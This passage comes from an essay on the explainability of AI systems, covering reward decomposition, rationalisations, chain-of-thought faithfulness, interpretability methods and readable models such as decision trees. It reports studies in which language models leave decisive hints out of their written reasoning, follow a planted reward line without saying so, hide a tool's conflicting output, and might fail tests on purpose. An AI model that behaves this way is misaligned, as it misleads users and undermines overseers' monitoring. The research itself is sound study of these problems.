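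For agents with many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here add up to 3, and the advantage of 6 for hypos outweighs them on its own, so the explanation can leave out the time spent playing.

The components can mislead if the agent learns them wrongly. In one small game, an agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The breakdown showed that it expected extra gold from every action except taking the treasure, which would have ended the game. The agent had been trained with HRA, which estimates each component as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that reward, so the total combined plans that the agent could not carry out together. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component for the action that is best overall,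 and prove that the values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) displayed the components of the expected reward as bars, which helped people understand an agent's behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the expected reward by time, which could show a parent whether the assistant predicts a hypo during the match or that night.

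The labels on reward components describe the rewards used in training, but the agent may respond to something else. If Langosco and colleagues had labelled their critic's only component "coin" and charted its value estimates, the "coin" bar would have been tallest when the agent was beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

### Reasons learned from human players

A program can also produce reasons for an agent's actions without recovering anything from the agent. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) worked with an agent that played Frogger, a game of getting a frog across a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing the game, which gave the researchers 225 actions paired with spoken reasons. They turned these into a grammar that generated many similar sentences, and trained a neural network to translate the game's state and the agent's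 move into such a sentence.

In 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, the network chose the kind of sentence that the grammar would produce in that situation. The test did not involve the agent's reasons for moving, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalisation need not reflect the real decision process.

Fifty-three adults then watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave these rationalisations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numerical values. The adults found the rationalising robot the most satisfying and the numerical one the least, although the numbers were the closest of the three to what the agent used.

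*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the method. One gave the explainer only the area around the frog, which is all a learning agent needs to play well. The other gave it the whole board and produced more detailed reasons, such as moving to the centre to have "more time to react" to cars from either side. Participants preferred detailed reasons when the context allowed them. But if the agent sees only nearby squares, a reason based on the whole board may cite a car that could not have affected the agent's move.

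These sentences have the intentional structure that Zerilli asks for, but nobody has shown that they track the agent's behaviour. A sentence written after a move can fit that move perfectly without predicting the next one.

### Measuring goals in trained agents

Recent work tries to measure goals instead of assuming them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. This separates lack of skill from lack of effort, but the experimenter chooses the goal in advance, so a low score would not show what else the agent was pursuing.

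Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had goals it had not been given as it moved through a grid towards a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When there were two equally short routes, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and it succeeded slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

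The behaviour could mean that the model wants keys, that it believes they might be useful, or that it picked up a habit from text about keys and doors. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They add that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a test, to serve those goals. Zerilli had set this possibility aside, arguing that supervised models are too simple to have ulterior motives. That is reasonable for a risk score, but not for every system that now runs on a neural network.

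*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and finds problems with both looking inside a system and watching its behaviour. That seems too pessimistic about simple agents, whose preferences can be surprisingly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in a maze. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, a choice its training had never included.

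They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the other pairs, which would not happen if the agent had no stable preferences.

The agents' preferences depended on their training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the new target lacked the preferred feature. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

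Brown and Young used these regularities to predict an agent's choices from its sequence of training tasks, without watching how that agent chose. Their method represents the agent's preferences by a few variables and simulates how training would change them. It predicted choices well, even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. An observer who knows how an agent was trained can therefore rule out some goals that its behaviour in training leaves open. But the researchers knew in advance that shape and colour were the relevant features in these mazes, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

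## What language models say about their reasons, and what their internals show

Suppose the diabetes team replaces its earlier versions with a chat assistant built on a language model. The model is data-driven, and nobody wrote a glucose rule into it or stored a goal there. By the argument so far, a faithful explanation of its advice would have to cite either the influence of its inputs or a mass of numbers that no family could use. But when the child types "Why?", the assistant can cite a rule, a goal, a belief or a feeling, or several at once: "You're at 4.6 with football coming up, and I'd be worried about you going low."

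The rule-based program could cite a rule, and the BDI agent could cite a goal, because each system contained what it cited. The language model can give either answer just as easily, whether or not it contains such a rule or goal.

### Where the answer to "why?" comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing, such as fiction, news and forum posts. In post-training, developers teach it to write the replies of one persona, usually an "AI Assistant". The paper compares this persona to a character in a novel that the model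 is writing.

Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no separate routine for answering WHY from a record. It takes in the child's "Why?" as more text and produces the explanation by the same process of prediction that produced the advice. Its training text contains many explanations of why people should eat before exercise, so it can write a good one whether or not the reasons it gives played any part in the advice. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this danger in text generators trained on human explanations.

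The model can still give a true answer. As it processes the word "Why?", it can use a mechanism called attention to draw on the internal activity it computed for earlier words. That activity may include some trace of how it arrived at the advice, but the model doesn't have to use it. Pretraining rewards matching what a person wrote, and post-training mostly rewards replies that seem good or reach correct results. Neither normally compares the explanation with the computation it is supposed to explain.

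### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ greatly from what its internals show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with more readable components and then follows how these affect one another on the way to the output.

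When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the total is around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one the researchers had traced.

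In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the two helices. This may be a different method or a different description of a similar one, but it also isn't the method taught at school.

The mismatch is unsurprising given how the model learned. It became good at addition because correct sums help to predict text, and it learned to describe addition from people's accounts of how they add. Training didn't require its description to match its method. The explanation about carrying the 1 is a sound argument for 95, much like the arguments that Wick and Thompson's second program constructed for users. But that program was meant to supply an argument, whereas the model was asked about its own method.

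### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because it comes first, it looks more like a record of the decision than an explanation invented afterwards, and a user might reasonably trust it more.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and biased the models towards particular options in two ways. In one version, the questions followed worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In the other, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, with the largest drop coming from the user's suggestion. The models' written reasoning often gave other grounds for the wrong option. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such answers, and only one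 mentioned the bias.

Developers had not trained those older models to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on models that had been trained to do so, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

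An explanation can leave things out and still be faithful, but these explanations give other considerations in place of the hint. If the model picks option C without the hint and option B with it, the considerations it lists in favour of B were available both times and did not lead it to B the first time. They may have played some part, but they can't explain the change. The diabetes network had the same fault when it relied on the day being Tuesday but its message mentioned only glucose and sport.

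Results differ between models and kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without reasoning training. The comparison used only one type of hint, which tempts a model to agree with the user. Other studies in the review found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints.

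Newer models can omit a decisive factor too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When the instructions included a line of code that awarded points for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the points. The researchers call this behaviour brittle because it depends on the exact prompt, but within the experiment, the added line of code clearly caused the even numbers.

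### When the model needs the steps

All of these tests use questions that the model can answer without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that such cases differ from those in which the written steps are part of the computation. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it, so a calculation with enough successive steps has to go through the text.

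Suppose a parent asks a language model how many snack bars to pack for a tournament. The model writes that three 40-minute matches make 120 minutes, that the child's plan allows one bar for every 30 minutes, and that four bars are therefore enough. A researcher could change 120 to 180 and let the model continue from there. If it then recommended six bars, that would be good evidence that the written total helped produce the answer. If it still recommended four, the written total would have had no effect on the answer.

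*Lie to Me* describes tests of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and looked at what happened to the answer. Faithfulness depended on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning, so a model has no single faithfulness score.

Even when a model's answer depends on a written step, that step may have an unstated cause. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine on its own, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4. (The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.) Tracing its internals showed that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. Changing the 0.8 in the text might well have changed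 the model's answer, which would have made the reasoning look faithful even though the 0.8 was derived from the user's answer.

The defence also covers fewer tasks as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tournament calculation that once needed four lines of written reasoning may soon need none, but the model could still write them because people like to see them.

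### Probes, features and interventions

If what a language model writes about its reasons is unreliable, researchers can look at its internal activity directly. At each layer, the model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Tools that make activations readable could allow explanations to include more of the model's states.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To find out whether the assistant registers that a child has no food, they could collect activations from conversations where this is true and others where it is false, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

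p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 in the first group and close to 0 in the second. Here h is the activation, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

A probe can also find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. They approximate each activation as a sum

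h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

in which each d is a direction from the dictionary and almost all of the strengths a are zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "rabbit" or "ends in 5". The name is a human interpretation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that reaching it can be difficult. They add that the dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict.

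Interventions test whether the model uses the information that a probe or feature detects. Researchers can add a direction to the activation (steering), remove it (ablation), or swap in a value from another text (patching), then see whether the output changes. For example, if removing the "no food" direction made the assistant recommend a snack the child doesn't have, the direction would be one cause of its advice, and an explanation could faithfully cite it.

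An intervention can test a single stage between input and output, which is its main advance over measuring the influence of input features. A Shapley value for the word "football" measures the combined effect of every stage between the word and the advice. An intervention can still mislead if the direction is badly named, or if the change pushes the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

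### Emotion concepts that affect the output

Sofroniew and colleagues did the most extensive study of this kind on feelings, looking for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. This gave them one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

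These vectors respond to more than emotional words. One set of prompts described taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations changed with the dose. Changing a glucose reading from 4.6 to 2.6 would probably have a similar effect.

To test for a causal role, the researchers listed 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair, presented in both orders. From the 4,032 choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

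The researchers then added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). The vectors also influenced how often the model cheated on tasks or flattered users.

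No programmer put these vectors in the system, but they influence what it does, unlike the fear that the basic version of CAAF computes. The diabetes assistant's "I'd be worried about you" could therefore, in principle, refer to something that helped produce the advice.

Showing that it did would take more work. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, but do not by themselves indicate whose emotion it is. An active "afraid" vector might reflect the child's fear or that of a parent in the conversation. Researchers would need to find the vector active when the model wrote "Eat something", remove it, and see whether the advice changed. They would also need to show that the word "worried" depended on the same vector, since the model could easily have written it because sympathetic assistants usually do.

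Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" but stress that their results do not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds that even the functional comparison is only partly justified. Emotions in people do not have the uniform neural signatures that one fixed vector per emotion would suggest. In animals and people, an emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors adjust the model's output without reorganising these. This criticism counts more against describing the model as afraid than against the narrower explanation that a representation of fear contributed to the reply.

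### From concepts to propositions

When people explain an action, they cite a whole proposition and an attitude towards it, such as believing that the match was at four or hoping that it would be cancelled. A list of active concepts isn't enough to give a reason, because it specifies neither. If "hypo", "football" and "child" are all active when the assistant gives its advice, it may have registered that the child will have a hypo during football, that she won't, or that she had one last week.

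Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes such as beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities, because these are central to how we explain people and will probably be central to how we explain AI too. The main challenge he sets is "thought logging", which means building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time.

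A BDI agent with a time-stamped log almost has this already. For a language model, someone would have to recover the log from the model's activations, which is hard for several reasons.

Most current tools find individual concepts, and combining these into a proposition requires knowing how the model represents which concept goes with which. A tool must then identify the model's attitude to the proposition. The model might treat "The child will have a hypo" as true, be considering it, attribute it to the parent, or be about to write it as a line for a character in a story. The log would also need a cut-off, because a model that can answer millions of questions about the world has, in some sense, millions of beliefs, and a parent wants only the three or four that affected the advice.

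Researchers also need to work out what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Suppose a state is active whenever the child has football, which is always on a Tuesday. Whether it represents football or Tuesday depends partly on what the model does with it, and partly on one's theory of how states get their content, which philosophers call psychosemantics. Chalmers examines methods based on such theories alongside probes, sparse autoencoders and chains of thought. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance would choose the reading that predicts better. Interventions also help, because a researcher can change the day while keeping the football match the same.

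### Translating activations into text

Recent methods describe a model's activations in sentences. *LatentQA* trains a second language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about the activations of the first. The decoder needs training examples with known answers, so the researchers generated activations paired with questions and answers about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that all methods of this type are limited because they can learn only from cases where somebody already knows what the activation contains.

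Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids the need for known answers. It uses two further copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs describing it.
2. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation.

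So a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the original numbers from it. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective links the explanation to the activation it describes, a link that a model's ordinary answers lack. But it doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

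One of their cases resembles the example of adding 36 and 59. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, so anyone reading the reply would assume that the number came from the tool.

The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then returned to that figure. They mentioned deception only while the model was writing its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of features supported the account of the calculation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's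 result.

Researchers can also edit the descriptions to test whether they matter. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbaliser's text indicated that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, this made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes, although it worked only about half the time. In the experiment with odd numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty", and the model became much more likely to give the odd number that the user had requested. The second result is more impressive because the edit didn't name a number.

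The verbaliser is still a language model, and it often made false statements about the input. Its descriptions of the rhyme referred to lines that were not in the prompt, and a description of a text about Korean history named a source the text did not cite. Training did not make these errors rarer. Statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

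Researchers can check for these errors because they have the input. They can't directly check a statement about what the model believes, such as when the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Instead, they varied things that should affect the belief, such as by making the test scenarios more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. This is a sensible way to validate the method in general, but it can't confirm a particular sentence about a particular reply.

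The verbaliser's descriptions also call for caution because it first learns to summarise the text up to the chosen token. A good summary is enough to reconstruct the activation fairly well, with 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance explained. A description of the diabetes assistant's activation might therefore mention the low reading because the child typed it, whether or not the advice depended on the reading.

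### Can a model report its own states?

The verbaliser is a separately trained copy. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, tests whether a model can report on itself without such help. Lindsey recorded the activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it rarely reported one when he had injected nothing.

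The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so a correct report must have depended on the internal state. This is an exception to the view that a model's account of itself is only a likely continuation of the text, but a weak one, since the model missed most of the injections.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. If he had also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model evidently consulted its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word, as a truthful self-explanation would require. But it invented the reason, because the intention had come from Lindsey.

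*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, offers a possible explanation for this mixture of success and failure. It describes a small set of representations that a model can report and reason with, amid a much larger volume of processing that it cannot report. The researchers find this set with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would alter the model's final layer at that token and all later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens reads an activation h as

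softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more disposed to produce, now or later.

When a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in its internal representations, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in its answer. Suppressing these representations left a model able to write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

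This division might explain the addition example. If the estimate of 92 and the rule about last digits are part of the processing that the model can't report, it can base its explanation only on what it knows about how people add. The paper does not test that sum, so this is a conjecture.

In one experiment in the paper, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although the training had not covered that behaviour. In those conversations the lens showed words like "honest" and "integrity", and removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement. What the model would say about its behaviour if asked had become one of the causes of that behaviour. Designers could perhaps use this to make a model's explanations of itself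 more faithful, by changing its behaviour to fit them.

The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards the positions with the noisiest contributions and more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

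### Giving up on the full account

Researchers once hoped to replace such partial readings with a complete description of the mechanism, which would have given a language model something like MYCIN's trace. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that aim. A full account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now studies questions such as what a model was "thinking" when it took an unwanted action and which parts of the context led to it. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

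In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons start with one idea and extend to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy", for instance, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks the field gave up too early on studying networks directly. Many researchers had concluded that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons when it runs out of room, and that it has to be untangled with a tool like a sparse autoencoder before it can be studied. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata argues that the classic evidence was misread.

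He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one job". If he is right, much of what looked unreadable in language models was readable all along. Knowing what each neuron responds to still would not directly give a parent an explanation, because a reply about a snack involves a great many neurons. It would be like having a printout of every rule in a very large expert system, without the trace showing which few mattered in a particular case.

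## Readable learned models and systems that combine designs

People can read some learned models in full, because "data-driven" and "black box" describe different properties. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She compares two ways of predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, which US courts have used in bail and parole decisions, is a score that experts designed using surveys. It is a black box because the company that sells it does not publish the formula. CORELS is a learning algorithm that fits a short list of rules to data. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

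1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model learned from data is readable, unlike the one experts designed by hand. Rudin reports that the two are about equally accurate.

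### A tree for the diabetes assistant

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of tests. Suppose the diabetes team has records of 1,000 afternoons, 160 of which included a hypo. An algorithm might learn this tree from them:

| Glucose | Sport within 60 minutes | Afternoons | Hypos | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 or above | Yes or no | 600 | 30 (5%) | Stay silent |
| Below 5.1 | No | 250 | 40 (16%) | Stay silent |
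| Below 5.1 | Yes | 150 | 90 (60%) | Advise eating |

A child with a reading of 4.6 and football in 40 minutes belongs in the bottom row. The assistant can explain its advice by citing that row: glucose is below 5.1, sport starts within an hour, and 90 of 150 such afternoons led to a hypo. The explanation is faithful because the program made only those two comparisons. The nurse can also check everything the tree can do, since it has only three groups, or "leaves".

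Nobody wrote the number 5.1. The algorithm tried many possible trees and kept the one with the best score. In Rudin's version, the best tree f minimises

(fraction of records misclassified by f) + λ × (size of f)

where λ is the extra error the designers will accept to make the tree smaller by one leaf. The tree above misses 70 hypos and gives unnecessary advice on 60 afternoons, so it misclassifies 13% of the records. If λ is 0.01, its score is 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16. A tree with one leaf that always stays silent misses all 160 hypos and scores 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, which is slightly worse.

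Finding the best tree is hard because some tests are useful only in combination. The glucose test alone would not reduce the errors. Only 130 of the 400 low readings led to a hypo, so even after a low reading, giving no warning would be right more often. An algorithm that kept only tests with an immediate benefit would therefore miss the combination of glucose and sport, which works well. Common tree-building methods use other scores that reduce this problem, but Rudin says they may still need 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most candidates without trying them, and it found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

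### Adding up curves

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) studies another readable design, the generalised additive model. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For the diabetes case, the formula might be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(glucose) + f₂(time until sport) + f₃(time since last meal)

where p is the risk of a hypo. Suppose b is −2.0 and the three curves give this child 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The total is 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 62%. Like Shapley values, these numbers divide a prediction among the inputs, but here the program itself uses them to make the prediction. The nurse can also look along the glucose curve. If its value at 5.5 is 0.2, the total falls to −0.5 and the risk to 38%.

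The curves can't represent interactions. The network in the earlier section on feature influence gave a risk of 0.10 with neither factor, 0.40 with low glucose, 0.20 with sport and 0.80 with both. An additive model that matches the first three figures must give 0.60 for both. Low glucose multiplies the odds by 6 and sport multiplies them by 2.25, so having both turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1.5 to 1. Designers can correct this by adding a joint surface for glucose and sport. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, selects such pairs automatically. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate.

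A model with this structure can still be hard to read. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the surfaces that EBMs and similar methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple smooth shape, and the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin focuses mainly on high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. Post-hoc explanations of a black box often come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. She argues that a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

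A model that closely imitates another may still rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. Zerilli thinks an explanation like ProPublica's can be valuable if it predicts the scores. Rudin would call it a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

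A readable model also helps people combine its output with what they know. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know it is left out. A parent who reads the diabetes tree can see that it ignores meals and be more careful when the child has skipped lunch. Simple models are also less prone to typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if people enter 1% of them wrongly, over half the forms will contain a mistake.

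Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" holds only for an imitation meant to stand in for the whole model. An explanation of one decision can leave out most of the model and still be accurate, just as one row of the tree accurately explains the advice to one child. But her practical worry remains, because a user who sees only the imitation cannot check it.

She suggests banning black boxes from certain decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The effect of a ban would depend on how often those alternatives are as accurate as the black boxes.

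### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the results helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

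A large medical study supports her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not. The EBM scored 0.843, and the best model, an opaque neural network called TabICL, scored 0.844. The choice of inputs mattered much more. Removing a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which can result from a heart attack, lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

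At one threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers edited its curves and reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. Using separate thresholds for men and women on an opaque model worked about as well, so closing the gap didn't require a readable model, but the EBM let people see what they were changing.

Broader comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. After tuning, the best model scored 1569 and the EBM 1292, which means the best model should win about five times in six. With default settings, the EBM was roughly level with two popular opaque methods. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that by September 2026 TabArena's top ten consisted entirely of foundation models for tables,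 which are large pretrained networks, and systems that automatically tune and combine many models. None of these is readable in the way a small tree is. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that one such foundation model beat CatBoost, a leading ensemble of trees, on 13 of 14 credit-default datasets.

The type of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes. The paper cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

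I think "myth" is too strong a word in 2026 for the trade-off between accuracy and readability, but readable models often lose only a little accuracy and sometimes none. To find out how much it would lose, the diabetes team would have to fit both kinds of model to its own records. Rudin's weaker rule would require sellers to make this comparison.

All this evidence comes from tabular data. A tree that tests the brightness of a photograph's 4,012th pixel is readable but uninformative. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Small readable models are even further behind deep learning in language, where none can hold a conversation with a child. The team could still use a tree to decide when to advise eating and a language model only for the conversation.

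### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

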